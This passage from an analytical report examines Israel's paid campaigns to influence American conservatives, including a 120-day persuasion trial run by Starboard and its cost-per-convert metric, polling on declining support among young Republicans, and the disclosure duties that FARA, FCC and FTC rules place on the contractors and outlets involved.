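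Starboard also runs several political websites and social media channels, including PolitiBrawl, which is on Substack and YouTube. In 2023 it owned the news sites BizPac Review and American Wire, according to Blaze Media's *Parler app sold, shut down by new owners*.

The contract terms Shaw reports do not establish that Starboard must use any of these outlets for Israel. They provide for "multichannel" work and continuous distribution of content, which could equally mean PolitiBrawl or text messages, e-mails and advertisements on other companies' platforms. Clock Tower X's first contract, by contrast, named Salem. On present evidence, Israel has hired the owner of some conservative outlets, but nobody has shown that it has bought anything in them.

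If Starboard did use its own sites, that would be harder for outsiders to discover than the purchases from Salem and Breitbart. Reporters found those purchases because a contractor paid another company and had to list the payment, but Starboard would not need to pay a separate company for space on PolitiBrawl. The best evidence would be a labelled copy of the material, or an article or video on the site with a notice that Starboard was distributing it for Israel.

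### The 120 days in order

The trial begins with what the contract terms "audience construction", in which Starboard decides whom to contact. The choice will affect the result. People who already like Israel cannot be converted, and committed opponents seldom will be, so a firm that wants a low cost per convert will look for people in between. That is sensible marketing, but the resulting cost would be a poor guide to persuading conservatives in general, especially since people on political mailing lists tend to follow politics more closely than most.

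Starboard could also set up a comparison group at this stage by randomly choosing half of its intended audience and sending that half nothing. Only chance would separate the halves, so any later difference in their opinions beyond sampling error would be due to the campaign. A comparison group picked afterwards, for instance from people who had ignored the messages, would be much less useful, because people who open a message about Israel probably differ from those who delete it, regardless of its content.

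The next step is the "baseline assessment", which measures opinions at the start. Starboard needs it to see who changes, but it can mislead if it is the only point of comparison. In a hypothetical example, Starboard recruits 10,000 people who say in a first survey that they view Israel unfavourably. Some of them answered carelessly or were undecided. If 500 of the 10,000 give a favourable answer in the next survey for that reason alone, Starboard will count them as converts even though it persuaded none of them.

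Starboard then distributes content continuously while running polls and "sentiment analysis", which usually means using software to sort comments and posts into positive and negative. Sentiment analysis is cheap and quick, but it measures only what people write in public, and most people who see a political video write nothing. A few enthusiasts could improve the tone of the comments while most viewers' opinions stayed the same. Polling is the better measure of opinion, provided that Starboard also questions people who did not respond to its messages.

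Running the two together lets Starboard drop messages that fail and send more of those that work, which LDRS would presumably want. But it also makes the final figure harder to interpret, because people contacted in the first month will have received a different campaign from those contacted in the last.

The last step, calculating the cost, depends on what "voice" means. Shaw takes it to mean a person whose view of Israel has changed, which is the natural reading. But an influencer marketing firm might also use "voice" for someone who speaks up online, in which case a convert would be an account that starts posting favourably. Even on Shaw's reading, Starboard has to decide whether moving from "very unfavourable" to "somewhat unfavourable" counts. A looser definition would produce more converts, and so a lower cost per convert, from the same answers.

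### What a changed opinion would cost

The cost per changed opinion is the total spending divided by the number of people whose opinions the campaign changed. The latter is the number of people reached multiplied by the campaign's effect on the share with favourable views.

Except for the $500,000 budget, the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that Starboard reaches 100,000 people, and that favourable views become 2 percentage points more common among them than in a similar group that received nothing. That is a net gain of 2,000 people, at a cost of $250 each. The campaign might have won over 3,000 people and put off 1,000.

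A survey would estimate the 2-point effect with a margin of error. If the true effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 points, the campaign persuaded between 500 and 3,500 people, at a cost of between $1,000 and about $143 each. The highest plausible cost per person is seven times the lowest, so a report that gave only "$250" would omit most of what LDRS needed to know.

Even that range, a margin of 1.5 points either way, would require roughly 8,500 respondents in each group if about half of each group views Israel favourably. With 1,000 in each, a respectable size for an opinion poll, the margin is about 4.4 points. The same 2-point result could then mean anything from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 2.4, so Starboard could not tell whether it had helped or harmed Israel.

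Starboard would need fewer interviews if it questioned the people in its baseline survey again, because comparing each person's later answer with their earlier one removes much of the random variation. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls by 64%, to about 3,100 in each group. A $500,000 budget might cover that many interviews, though they would leave less money for persuasion.

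Without an untreated group, Starboard could only compare opinions before and after. If favourable views among the 100,000 people rose by 2 points over the 120 days, Starboard would not know how much of that rise would have happened anyway, so it could not work out the cost of persuasion.

| Change among similar people who received nothing | Effect of the campaign | People changed, net | Cost per person |
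|---|---|---|---|
| Down 1 point | Up 3 points | 3,000 | $167 |
| No change | Up 2 points | 2,000 | $250 |
| Up 1.5 points | Up 0.5 points | 500 | $1,000 |
| Up 3 points | Down 1 point | 1,000 lost | No converts to price |

Every row fits the same before-and-after surveys. Starboard would see a 2-point rise and could report $250 in good faith even if the campaign had made matters worse.

People who answer a survey favorably just after watching a moving video may also return to their earlier opinions within weeks. If only a quarter of the 2,000 still held their new opinion three months later, each lasting change would cost $1,000. To find out, Starboard would have to stop sending messages, wait, and survey both groups again.

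The steps Shaw lists include neither an untreated group nor a later survey. The "baseline assessment" provides only the "before" half of a before-and-after comparison. Starboard could still add an untreated group cheaply, since the only cost would be the interviews, and LDRS would be wise to insist on one. An outside pollster would also help, because Starboard has an interest in a low number if it hopes for a larger contract.

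Even if the $250 figure were reliable, a bigger campaign would probably cost more per person persuaded, because a campaign that starts with the easiest people to persuade has to move on to harder ones. At $250 each, changing the views of just 1% of the people in Starboard's database would cost $62.5 million, more than Clock Tower X's entire contract.

### The election and the wait for results

The trial was poorly suited to influencing the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, although Starboard registered six days before them. Election day was only 21 days after the signing, and Starboard had to build its audience and measure opinions before it could send much out. If the 120 days run from the signing, 99 of them fall after the election.

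Timing is a bigger problem for the measurement. A baseline survey in late October would have reached people in the last days of an election campaign, and a final one in February will reach them at a quieter time. In early December Gadi Eisenkot said he had formed a new Israeli government, which may improve or worsen some Americans' views of Israel. Bimot's agreement allows up to 12 weeks of paid promotion on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and some people in Starboard's audience may see those videos too. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of all these changes, good or bad, to Starboard. A randomly chosen untreated group would experience the same changes, so Starboard could subtract their effects.

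Starboard filed its registration 15 days after signing the contract, five days past the legal limit if its work as an agent began at signing. The delay may have an explanation, such as a later starting date in the contract.

Starboard does not appear to have commented publicly on the deal. Kurunç reported on 5 December that LDRS, Stagwell and the Israeli foreign ministry had not commented publicly on the related Bimot filings.

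No results have appeared, and it would be early for them. Counting from the signing, the trial was less than halfway through on 5 December and should end around 10 February 2027. Starboard's later filings should show the payments, but the law does not require it to publish a private report to its client. The "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice" may therefore never become public unless Starboard or LDRS decides to advertise it, which they would be more likely to do if the number were favorable.

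## Why conservative audiences were chosen

Most of the outlets known to have taken Israeli money are conservative or Christian, and most of the contractors came from Republican politics. In the comparison below, "space" means advertising, "content" means programmes, posts or events made for Israel, and "access" means trips and meetings for people with their own audiences.

| Buyer | Outlet or recipient | Sum | Date | Audience | Paid for |
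|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | Salem | Over $500,000 | By May 2026 | Christian conservatives | Space; the contract also promised content |
| Targeted Communications | Breitbart | $40,000 | November 2025 | Conservatives | Space |
| Targeted Communications | The Daily Caller | $7,500 | October 2025 | Conservatives | Space |
| Targeted Communications | X | $1,976,014 | January to March 2026 | Undisclosed | Space |
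| Ministry of Tourism | "Verdict with Ted Cruz", through iHeartMedia | Undisclosed | Summer 2026 | Christian travellers | Space, read by a host |
| Foreign ministry | Sar-El, for a series on TBN | Over $300,000 | June to December 2025 | Evangelicals | Content |
| Foreign ministry | Eagles' Wings | $700,000 | September 2025 | Evangelicals | Content and access |
| Israeli government | Show Faith by Works | $3.2 million | From September 2025 | Evangelicals | Content |
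| Foreign ministry | Israel365's influencer trip | $93,000 | June 2025 | Young "America First" conservatives | Access |
| Foreign ministry | Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce delegation | $120,000 | June 2025 | Conservative media figures | Access |
| Bridges Partners | 14 to 18 influencers | $900,000 budget | June to November 2025 | Undisclosed | Content |
| LDRS | Starboard | $500,000 | October 2026 | Probably conservatives | Content and polling |
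| Havas | SKDK | $600,000 deal, $150,000 paid | April 2025 | Social media users | Content and media relations |
| Havas | Yoav Davis, influencer | $161,500 | From January 2024 | The left, according to the Journal | Content |

### Israel's stated reasons

The foreign ministry's procurement document for the Israel365 trip, which the Quincy Institute translated, gives the clearest written explanation. The ministry wrote that with the rise of the "America First and MAGA" movement, "it is vital for Israel that this movement adopts a pro-Israel stance". It added that older Republicans still supported Israel but that positive views were declining in every age group.

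The institute's text dates the document to June 2025, but its footnote gives 15 July. If the July date is right, the ministry was writing after Tucker Carlson, Steve Bannon and two Republican members of Congress broke with Trump over Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June. The document justified a single $93,000 trip, so applying its reasoning to the advertisements in Salem or Breitbart is an inference.

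Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a similar reason at the end of 2025, when he met evangelical leaders in Florida. He told them that after seven military fronts, Israel faced an eighth, for the hearts and minds of young people in the West, particularly in the United States. JNS's *Netanyahu pledges support for global Christian communities under Islamic threat* quotes him as adding "and for me, especially on the conservative wing of the United States", words that Fox News left out when it quoted the sentence. He had reason to flatter an audience of conservative Christians, but he had already raised the subject in February 2025, when he met evangelical leaders in Washington. One of them, Mike Evans, told Jewish Insider (2025) that Netanyahu had asked them to mobilise the next generation to support Israel, though according to the Quincy Institute no young evangelicals attended that meeting.

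The official purpose of Clock Tower X's contract is to combat antisemitism, with no mention of party. But a foreign ministry official told Time that another objective was to stop young conservatives drifting away, Ynet reported. The official said Parscale had argued that his role in Trump's campaign and his knowledge of MAGA culture made him uniquely able to reach them.

Israeli officials seem to have been unprepared for the problem. Jon Hoffman of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, visited Israel in late 2025 and told the Quincy Institute that officials there had always assumed the American right would support them and "did not plan for this."

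### What the polls found

Polling confirmed the trend the officials described. Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* reports a survey of 3,507 US adults conducted from 23 to 29 March 2026. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 58% had a favourable opinion of Israel and 41% an unfavourable one. Among those in this group who were under 50, 57% had an unfavourable opinion, up from 50% a year earlier. Among all adults, the unfavourable share rose from 42% in 2022 to 60% in 2026.

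In a larger survey from 4 to 17 May, Pew Research Center asked 12,574 adults separately about the Israeli people and the Israeli government. According to its report *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative*, 65% of Republicans viewed the government favourably in 2022, 63% in 2024, 55% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. Among Democrats, the share fell from 35% to 16% over the same four years. Israel therefore still had far more support to lose among Republicans than among Democrats.

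Only 28% of Republicans under 30 view the Israeli government favourably, compared with 75% of those aged 65 and over. The figure for younger Republicans is closer to that for Democrats aged 65 and over (21%).

Two other surveys had similar results for evangelicals. Michigan Public's *Support for Israel among U.S. conservatives is starting to crack. Here's why* (2025) cites polling by Shibley Telhami of the University of Maryland, and the Quincy Institute cites a Marquette University Law School survey.

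| Survey | Question | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | Opinion of Israel | 57% of Republicans aged 18–49 unfavourable | "Large majorities" of Republicans 50 and over favourable |
| Pew Research Center, May 2026 | Opinion of the Israeli people | 42% of Republicans aged 18–29 favourable | 83% of Republicans 65 and over favourable |
| Pew Research Center, May 2026 | Opinion of the Israeli government | 28% of Republicans aged 18–29 favourable | 75% of Republicans 65 and over favourable |
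| Telhami, reported November 2025 | Sympathy with Israel over the Palestinians | 32% of evangelicals aged 18–34 | More than 30 points higher |
| Marquette, December 2025 | "Support" for Israel, exact wording not quoted | 39% of evangelicals aged 18–29 | 70% of evangelicals over 60 |

The Marquette figures are the least reliable, because "support" could mean several things and the sample of young evangelicals may have been small. Marquette's national survey in July 2026 had 1,076 respondents. If the December survey was about as large, and if a quarter of its respondents were evangelicals and a fifth of those were under 30, then the 39% comes from about 54 people and has a margin of error of about 13 points. There would still be a gap between young and old, but it could easily be 20 points or 40.

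The gap in support for Israel between younger and older evangelicals predates the Gaza war. Brookings' *As Israel increasingly relies on US evangelicals for support* describes polls that asked whether the United States should lean toward Israel, toward the Palestinians or toward neither side. By October 2018, the difference between evangelicals under 35 and their elders had already widened significantly. *Support for Israel Takes Nosedive Among Young Evangelicals, Survey Finds* (Goins-Phillips, 2021) reported a Barna Group poll in which 33.6% of young evangelicals supported Israel in the conflict with the Palestinians. That is close to Telhami's figure four years later, though the questions and age groups differ. A campaign designed to repair the damage from one war may therefore face a slower decline in support that began before it.

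Pro-Israel writers interpret the evidence more hopefully. The JNS opinion column *When populism beats policy* cites a survey in which 55% of younger Republicans called support for Israel "very" or "extremely" important. Israel365 News' *The MAGA Youth Are Still Pro-Israel* argues that young conservatives remain friendly but are vulnerable to hostile propaganda, such as the claim that Israel killed John F. Kennedy. Israel365 ran the influencer trip for the foreign ministry, and its argument supports running more trips. Still, the 55% figure and Pew's 57% unfavourable figure could both be accurate, because a person can dislike what Israel is doing and think the alliance important. Such people are probably the ones a campaign has the best chance of persuading.

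### Talk radio and Generation Z

In its first contract, Clock Tower X promised to tailor at least 80% of its content to Generation Z. The contract also named Salem, a company built on talk radio, which generally has an older audience. Salem is an odd choice if the aim was to persuade young conservatives, and Pew's figures suggest that older conservatives need the least persuading.

Exact audience ages would help, but Salem's published figures cover page views, subscribers and fans, and Targeted Communications disclosed nothing about the readers it wanted at Breitbart or The Daily Caller. Marquette Law School's July survey (2026) is a partial substitute. Respondents reported which sources they had used for political news in the past month and whether they approved of Trump. The survey did not list Salem, Breitbart or The Daily Caller by name or give ages for each audience. Multiplying the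 size of each source's audience by its Trump approval rate gives a rough estimate of how many of his supporters a buyer could reach through that source.

| Source | Share of adults using it | Of whom approve of Trump | Trump approvers reached, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 29% | 68% | 20% |
| Social media | 41% | 39% | 16% |
| Local radio | 24% | 47% | 11% |
| Podcasts | 10% | 58% | 6% |
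| Newsmax | 6% | 85% | 5% |

About 40% of adults approve of Trump. Social media reaches about two-fifths of them, three times as many as Newsmax, though most social media users disapprove of him. A buyer who wanted to reach conservatives, especially young ones, would have good reason to spend on social media, even if some of the money went to reaching other people. That may be why Targeted Communications spent so much more on X than on the two conservative sites.

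The Salem purchase conflicts less with the 80% rule than it appears to. The rule applies to the content Clock Tower X produces, so one-fifth of that content could be for any audience, and the purchase used only about 3% of the money that Havas had sent by May. The purchase was also for online advertising, and Salem's podcasts may well have younger listeners than its radio stations. But none of this explains why Parscale chose Salem over other companies with podcasts and websites.

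### Holding the base

The explanation with the most evidence is that Israel was trying to hold a base it had long relied on. The ministry's document, Netanyahu's remarks, the official who spoke to Time and Parscale's own account of his aims all support it. The Quincy Institute quotes Chad Schnitger of Show Faith by Works as saying, "Even in politics, you shore up your base, right?" He said the message to Christians was that this is what they have always believed.

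Israeli politicians have courted American evangelical leaders since the 1967 war, which many evangelicals saw as fulfilling a prophecy that Jews would control Jerusalem. They gave one of these leaders, the preacher Jerry Falwell, a private jet. Working through leaders made sense when congregations followed them. By June 2026, the Israeli security think tank INSS was warning that conservatives were no longer one pro-Israel bloc and that Israel needed separate approaches to older evangelicals, younger ones, Catholics and the America First wing, among others (INSS, 2026).

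Parscale rejected the charge that he pays conservatives to back Israel, telling Time that this was "like suggesting I have to pay the sun to rise". He meant influencers who already agree with him, and he may be right about them. But if their support is that dependable, advertising to their most loyal listeners is a poor use of Israel's money. His contract makes more sense if the advertising is aimed at their less committed followers.

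### Reaching the party in power

Republicans held the White House and Congress throughout 2025 and 2026. Israel relies on Washington for diplomatic cover and billions of dollars in annual aid, as Axios noted when Parscale registered, but Republican voters had begun to question the aid. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the policy arm of the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian group, a plurality of Republicans opposed a new ten-year agreement on US-funded weapons. Israel would therefore have had reason to seek Republican voters' support whether or not it expected that support to last.

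This is a reasonable inference, but the Israeli statements quoted in press reports are about the movement and its young people, not about votes in Congress or Trump's decisions. The suggestion that Israel was aiming at Trump himself comes from American officials. One US intelligence official told Time that the campaign was unusual because it targeted the president's political base instead of swing voters or the general public.

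Salem could be useful for that purpose, since politicians appear on its programmes. Trump told the Salem host Hugh Hewitt in April 2024 that Israel was "absolutely losing the PR war".

Parscale's personal access to Trump is a weaker explanation for the contract. According to Ynet's summary of the Journal article, he is no longer in regular contact with the president, though he has ties to the family. Other governments, including Saudi Arabia, India and Qatar, have typically paid lobbyists from Trump's circle tens of thousands of dollars a month. Israel could therefore have hired someone to lobby the White House for a small fraction of the $4.5 million a month it agreed to pay Parscale for content, advertising and websites.

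### Answering critics and rival governments

Conservative critics of Israel became much more prominent in 2025. Religion News Service describes attacks on Christian Zionists by Carlson and the podcaster Candace Owens, and Kirk warned the Israeli government in a letter that hostility on social media was spreading into the "conservative MAGA community". Israel had an obvious motive to reply where conservatives would see it. It may have chosen The Daily Caller, which Carlson co-founded, and Breitbart, which Bannon used to run, to compete for the two men's followers, but no one has produced an instruction to that effect, and $47,500 would be very little to spend on it.

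It is also doubtful how much of the decline the critics caused. According to the JNS column, Carlson appeals more to younger Republicans, but people who like him are not necessarily hostile to Israel or Jews. Jonathan Brenneman, a co-founder of Christians for a Free Palestine, gave the Quincy Institute a different explanation. He said young Christians on the left and the right "watched Gaza get flattened in real time". Brenneman campaigns for the Palestinians, but if he is even partly right, replying to Carlson does not address that cause of the decline.

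Israel's allies also defend the campaign as a response to influence efforts by Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement. Netanyahu has blamed the fall in support for Israel on bot farms controlled by foreign governments, and told CBS's 60 Minutes in May 2026 that it "correlates almost 100%" with the rise of social media. Qatar, a regional rival, has run a large lobbying operation in Washington. Quincy Institute researchers found that firms registered for Qatari interests gave $4.1 million to American political campaigns between 2023 and 2025, and that Qatar's lobbyists were better than any other country's at getting in-person meetings with officials.

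This might persuade an Israeli minister to spend more, but it is hard to see why it would be a reason to target conservatives. The institute says Qatar's money went to think tanks, politicians and lobbyists, and advertising in Breitbart does not counter that kind of influence. To explain the choice, Israel's allies would need evidence that Iran or Qatar was winning over American conservatives in particular, and they offer none in the published accounts.

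### Consultants and their contacts

The Intercept, Responsible Statecraft and Shaw reported that Israel hired contractors with long experience selling to Republican campaigns and conservative audiences. Such contractors know the sales staff at conservative outlets and have worked with their audiences before, so some Israeli money would probably have reached those outlets even if the ministry had asked only to reach "Americans".

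The sequence of events partly supports this explanation. Parscale flew to Israel with his proposal in late 2024, at least six months before the ministry wrote that winning over MAGA was vital. He may have helped convince officials that they needed the audience he could supply. Alternatively, they may have already been worried and hired him for that reason. Netanyahu's request to evangelical leaders in February 2025 shows that the concern existed early, but it also came after Parscale's visit.

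The base's wavering support for Israel better explains the campaign as a whole, because the ministry used it to justify spending on trips and pastors that had nothing to do with Parscale. Parscale's job at Salem explains the choice of that company better than any poll does. The small purchases at Breitbart and The Daily Caller may need no special explanation, since a Republican firm with millions to spend would naturally buy a few thousand dollars' worth of space on sites it knows.

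Consultants' habits only partly explain the choice of conservative audiences. Targeted Communications contacted Fox News more than twice as often as CNN, but it also approached CNN, the BBC and other mainstream outlets, so a Republican firm does not necessarily limit itself to Republican media when the client wants a wide audience.

### How much of the money was for conservatives

The named purchases at Salem, Breitbart and The Daily Caller total about $547,500, roughly 1% of the $56.4 million combined value of the Clock Tower X and Targeted Communications contracts. The comparison is slightly unfair because the advertisements were bought by spring 2026, while the contract instalments run to October. The purchases equal 2.2% of the roughly $24.9 million that the two firms had reported receiving.

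Both figures are minimums. Portman Road's $5 million was partly for media placement, and Targeted Communications' unnamed consultant received $750,000. If both sums had gone entirely to conservative outlets, the total would be about $6.3 million, or a quarter of the money received. That is very unlikely, because Portman Road also did polling and consulting. The share for conservative media is therefore probably between 2% and 25%, and most likely towards the lower end.

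More of the contract money was for reaching conservative audiences directly than for conservative outlets. The contracts with Show Faith by Works, Eagles' Wings, Sar-El, Israel365 and the Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce total about $4.4 million, eight times the total for the three outlets. Starboard's trial would add $500,000 if its audience is conservative, as its lists suggest.

Israel spent much less on work that seemed aimed at the left. SKDK's deal and Yoav Davis's contract were worth about $760,000 together, and SKDK withdrew after Israel had paid only a quarter of its share. Even these are uncertain examples. SKDK is aligned with the Democrats, but a bot programme on TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn would not have reached only Democrats. SKDK also runs the 10/7 Project, which promotes support for Israel in both parties.

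Davis founded Jews of NY, an Instagram account with nearly 200,000 followers. Israel paid him $8,000 for the second half of January 2024, when several of the account's videos called on Hamas to release its hostages, a message not specific to one party. The Journal's case for placing him on the left rests more on appearances like the one he made at Jerusalem's Pride parade in June 2026, where he called Israel the safest place in the Middle East for LGBTQ people. He does not disclose whether Israel paid for his posts or travel. Stagwell's pitch was not aimed only at evangelicals either. Its chief executive, Mark Penn, complained to The Jerusalem Post in December 2025 that young people "don't know about gay rights in Israel", and he thought Israel could win back many of the 15% he considered confused or misinformed.

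The largest purchases were not obviously aimed at any political group. In June 2025, Israel's advertising agency began a campaign on Google, Meta and X that cost about $45 million, according to the Quincy Institute, and included ads denying that people in Gaza were starving. It is unclear how much of that money was spent on reaching Americans, but the total is more than eighty times what the three conservative outlets received.

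Whether conservatives were the main target therefore depends mostly on how one classifies Clock Tower X, whose contract is worth several times as much as the other contracts aimed at conservatives and liberals combined. Parscale and the ministry official both described young conservatives as one goal among others. The contract covers a nationwide campaign, four-fifths of it aimed at a generation in which conservatives are a minority. The campaign's text messages reached a Jewish artist who supports some of the same causes and a Christian woman in Florida who had already turned against the war in Gaza. Its websites are available to any chatbot user who asks about Israel.

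## What the law requires buyers and outlets to disclose

FARA requires the contractor that spends a foreign government's money to make disclosures. An outlet that only sells the contractor an advertisement normally has no duty under FARA to register or to tell its audience who paid. Radio stations have separate disclosure duties under broadcasting law, which does not cover websites or podcasts. Federal rules on paid endorsements cover influencers, but mainly when they promote something for sale.

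### Who must register

The Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, which reproduces the statute, sets two conditions for being an agent. The person must act at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, such as a government, or of someone whose activities that government finances wholly or "in major part". The person must also do certain work, which can include lobbying officials, trying to sway the public on policy, or acting as a "publicity agent", someone who spreads information of any kind, including through advertising.

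Under FARA's wording about financing, a subcontractor that takes instructions from Clock Tower X may have to register even if it has never dealt with anyone in Israel. Israel's alliance with the United States does not exempt its agents. FARA exempts agents of governments whose defence the president deems vital to America's own, but the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in July 2026, notes that no government currently has that status.

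Read literally, the term "publicity agent" could cover a newspaper that prints an embassy's advertisement. The law firm Covington's handbook, *A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), lists media organisations among the many bodies that such a broad law could reach. Congress therefore excluded American news outlets that meet certain conditions from the definition of an agent.

### When an outlet is outside the law

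The exclusion covers American news and press services, and publications that file certain information with the Postal Service. It applies only to their genuine journalistic activities, which expressly include accepting advertisements. US citizens must own at least 80% of the outlet, and its officers and directors must be US citizens. No foreign principal may own, control, subsidise or finance it, and neither a foreign principal nor an agent required to register may determine any of its policies.

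On the known facts, Breitbart and The Daily Caller had no duty to register, because each sold a small amount of advertising. The Daily Caller did not recognise the buyer's name, but that does not affect this conclusion.

The exclusion does not mention broadcasters, websites or podcasts. A news site can plausibly call itself a news service, but a talk-radio network or a senator's podcast has a weaker claim. An outlet that does not meet the exclusion's conditions is not automatically an agent. The U.S. government would still have to show that the outlet acted at Israel's request or direction, and selling an advertisement at the usual price is poor evidence of that.

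An agreement to carry a government's content is better evidence that a company is acting as a foreign agent. In 2019 a federal court in Florida held that RM Broadcasting, which bought airtime on a Washington-area station for the Russian state network Sputnik, had to register as one. The company argued that it merely resold airtime, but its contract required it to transmit Sputnik's programmes unaltered. The ruling did not apply to the station. Still, an American outlet that agreed to take scripts from Israel's contractors would run a greater risk of having to register than one that sold them a banner ad.

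### What a registrant must file, and when

A registrant must report any change to its contracts, staff or clients within ten days. It must also account for its money every six months, in a statement due 30 days after the period ends. Targeted Communications Global's statement for the half-year to 31 March 2026 was therefore due by the end of April, but the Justice Department received it on 30 June. The department can grant extensions for good cause, so the date alone does not prove a violation.

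Clock Tower X filed its new work order, *Exhibit B* (2026), on 7 June. The order is dated 2 June, but its fee applies from 1 April. If Havas and Clock Tower X agreed the higher fee in April, they should have told the department then.

Registrants must also file a copy of anything they distribute for the client within 48 hours of first sending it out, though the U.S. Department of Justice lets them file broadcasts and videos monthly. Clock Tower X seems to have organised its work around the 48-hour deadline. The department's list shows that the firm filed material every second day from 6 to 30 July 2026.

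### The label

The material must carry a conspicuous notice that names the registrant and the foreign principal and says more information is available at the Justice Department. Clock Tower X's *Strong Allies. Safer America* (2026) follows the official wording almost exactly. Its notice describes the images as "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel" and refers readers to the department in Washington. Naming Israel is more informative than naming Havas, which the firm's June contract form lists as the foreign principal.

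Readers can learn from the notice who is behind the message, but not what it cost or where else it ran. The notice must also be legible when it appears, and a copy in a government file cannot show whether it was.

Targeted Communications told the department that it had neither filed copies of its materials nor labelled them. It may have a defence for the "Freedom Not Terror" advertisements on YouTube, because LAPAM ran those itself. FARA requires agents in the United States to label their materials, but a foreign government is not its own agent, so Israel can buy advertising directly from a company like Google without attaching a FARA notice. The defence is weaker for X, where Targeted Communications paid for the advertising.

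If the firm labels its material in future, the notice may not help readers much, because the official wording requires only the client's name. Targeted Communications Global's *Amendment* (2026) shortened that name to LAPAM, through Havas.

### Radio, websites and podcasts

The Communications Act requires a station to announce that a broadcast was paid for and who paid. Under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, a station that knows an agency is buying for someone else, or could find out with reasonable diligence, must name the client. A radio station that saw "LAPAM" on an order would have had to ask what it was. For an ordinary commercial, naming the sponsor or product is enough if listeners can tell it is an advertisement.

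The law also covers payments to a producer instead of a station. If TBN's broadcast stations carried "Insights", Sar-El had to tell them that Israel had paid for the content, and the stations then had to tell viewers.

In 2021 the FCC added rules requiring stations to ask customers who lease airtime whether they are foreign governments or their registered agents. If they are, the station must broadcast a set announcement naming the government body and the country. The rules did not originally cover short advertising spots. In 2024 the commission extended them to paid spots on political issues but exempted advertisements of any length for commercial goods and services. It postponed compliance in 2025, so an issue spot sold that year may have needed only the ordinary sponsorship announcement.

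None of these rules covers websites or podcasts, so they would not have applied to Clock Tower X's known purchase from Salem, which was online advertising, or to the "Visit Israel" messages on "Verdict". But a station that broadcasts a podcast episode has to follow them.

### Paid endorsements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects influencers to disclose any connection with an advertiser that could affect how much followers trust a recommendation. Under its endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, these connections include free travel as well as money. The disclosure has to be hard to miss, and the FTC can take action against the advertiser and its agency as well as the influencer.

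The FTC has authority over commerce, though, and its guides deal with products, services and brands. They would cover an influencer who accepts a free trip and recommends a hotel in Tel Aviv. A paid post defending an Israeli air strike promotes nothing for sale, and the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than advertising, so the FTC would probably not act. FARA is the main federal disclosure law for such posts.

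### Three examples

Suppose a registered contractor pays for a radio spot, a website banner and an influencer's post to argue that America needs Israel as an ally.

| Example | What the contractor must do | What the outlet or influencer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second radio spot | Open with the FARA notice, read aloud, and file a recording | The station announces who paid and for whom; under the FCC's 2024 rules, it names Israel in the set wording |
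| Website banner | Put the FARA notice in the banner and file a copy within 48 hours | The site has no duty under FARA or the FCC's rules |
| Influencer's post | Make sure that the post carries the FARA notice, and file a copy within 48 hours | An influencer who counts as an agent must register and label the post; the FTC's rules apply if it also promotes something for sale |

The notice fits poorly in short or small ads. Clock Tower X's version is 27 words long and takes about eleven seconds to read aloud, more than a third of the radio spot. It would be barely legible on a small banner.

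A tourism advertisement is harder to classify. FARA exempts private, non-political commerce, but Justice Department guidance withholds that exemption from work that a foreign government directs or that directly promotes its public interests. A tourism ministry's campaign could be denied the exemption on either ground, although iHeartMedia, as the seller of the airtime, would have a better claim to it than the agency that designed the campaign.

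### The consultant without a name

Ben Freeman's complaint about Targeted Communications' $750,000 payment to an unnamed consultant has a good legal basis. FARA requires a "detailed statement" of spending, which according to Responsible Statecraft must have "a degree of specificity necessary to permit meaningful public evaluation". The public can hardly evaluate a payment without knowing who received it.

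Targeted Communications named its other suppliers and has not explained why it did not name the consultant. It could argue that the statute requires details of the spending but does not explicitly require the name of every recipient. It could also argue that a consultant who only supplied research is not an agent, but that concerns whether the consultant had to register, not whether the firm had to name it.

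The Justice Department could settle the matter without prosecuting by notifying the firm that its statement is deficient. The firm would then have ten days to correct the statement or stop working for Israel. Accepting a filing does not mean the department has approved it.

### Influencers who have not registered

Public Citizen and the Quincy Institute argue in their letter, *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents*, that the 14 to 18 people working for Bridges Partners are unregistered agents of Israel because they engage in political activities at its direction and for its money. An anonymous FARA lawyer interviewed by Responsible Statecraft agreed that the law requires their disclosure, possibly through the short-form registration for individuals who work for a registered firm. Bridges Partners' *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025) requires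 little more than addresses, a role and the name of the foreign principal.

JTA's *Israel's secret 'Esther Project'* (2025) also reported the firm's stated purpose of promoting cultural interchange. That purpose is unlikely to exempt the influencers from FARA, which exempts scholarly and artistic work only if it includes no political activity. The influencers would have a better defence if the firm had let them post whatever they liked, because payment alone does not make someone an agent. Sincerely believing the message would not be a defence, because the test is at whose request they acted.

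The complaint is therefore convincing about posts the firm commissioned, but it would be much weaker against someone who took a free trip with no obligation to post.

FARA also bars agents from signing contracts with foreign principals that tie payment to the success of political activity. Time's sources said Parscale's network paid influencers by impressions and engagement, which Parscale denies. Such a deal might still be lawful, because impressions count how often a post is shown rather than whether it persuades, and the influencers may have contracted with an American firm.

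Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (2026), a Florida Republican, and three colleagues from both parties proposed the Foreign Propaganda Disclosure Act to remove any doubt about whether influencers count as publicity agents. The bill would add anyone with a monetised social media account to the definition, which is already broad enough to include most influencers. Going by Luna's summary, it would not change the requirement that publicity agents act at a foreign principal's request, so an influencer could still argue that they were merely collaborating.

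### An executive who is also an agent

FARA does not require Brad Parscale to label work he does only as a Salem executive. Critics such as The American Conservative have focused on the conflict of interest. His two jobs also raise the question of whether Salem qualifies for FARA's news exclusion, which an outlet loses if someone who must register as an agent determines any of its policies.

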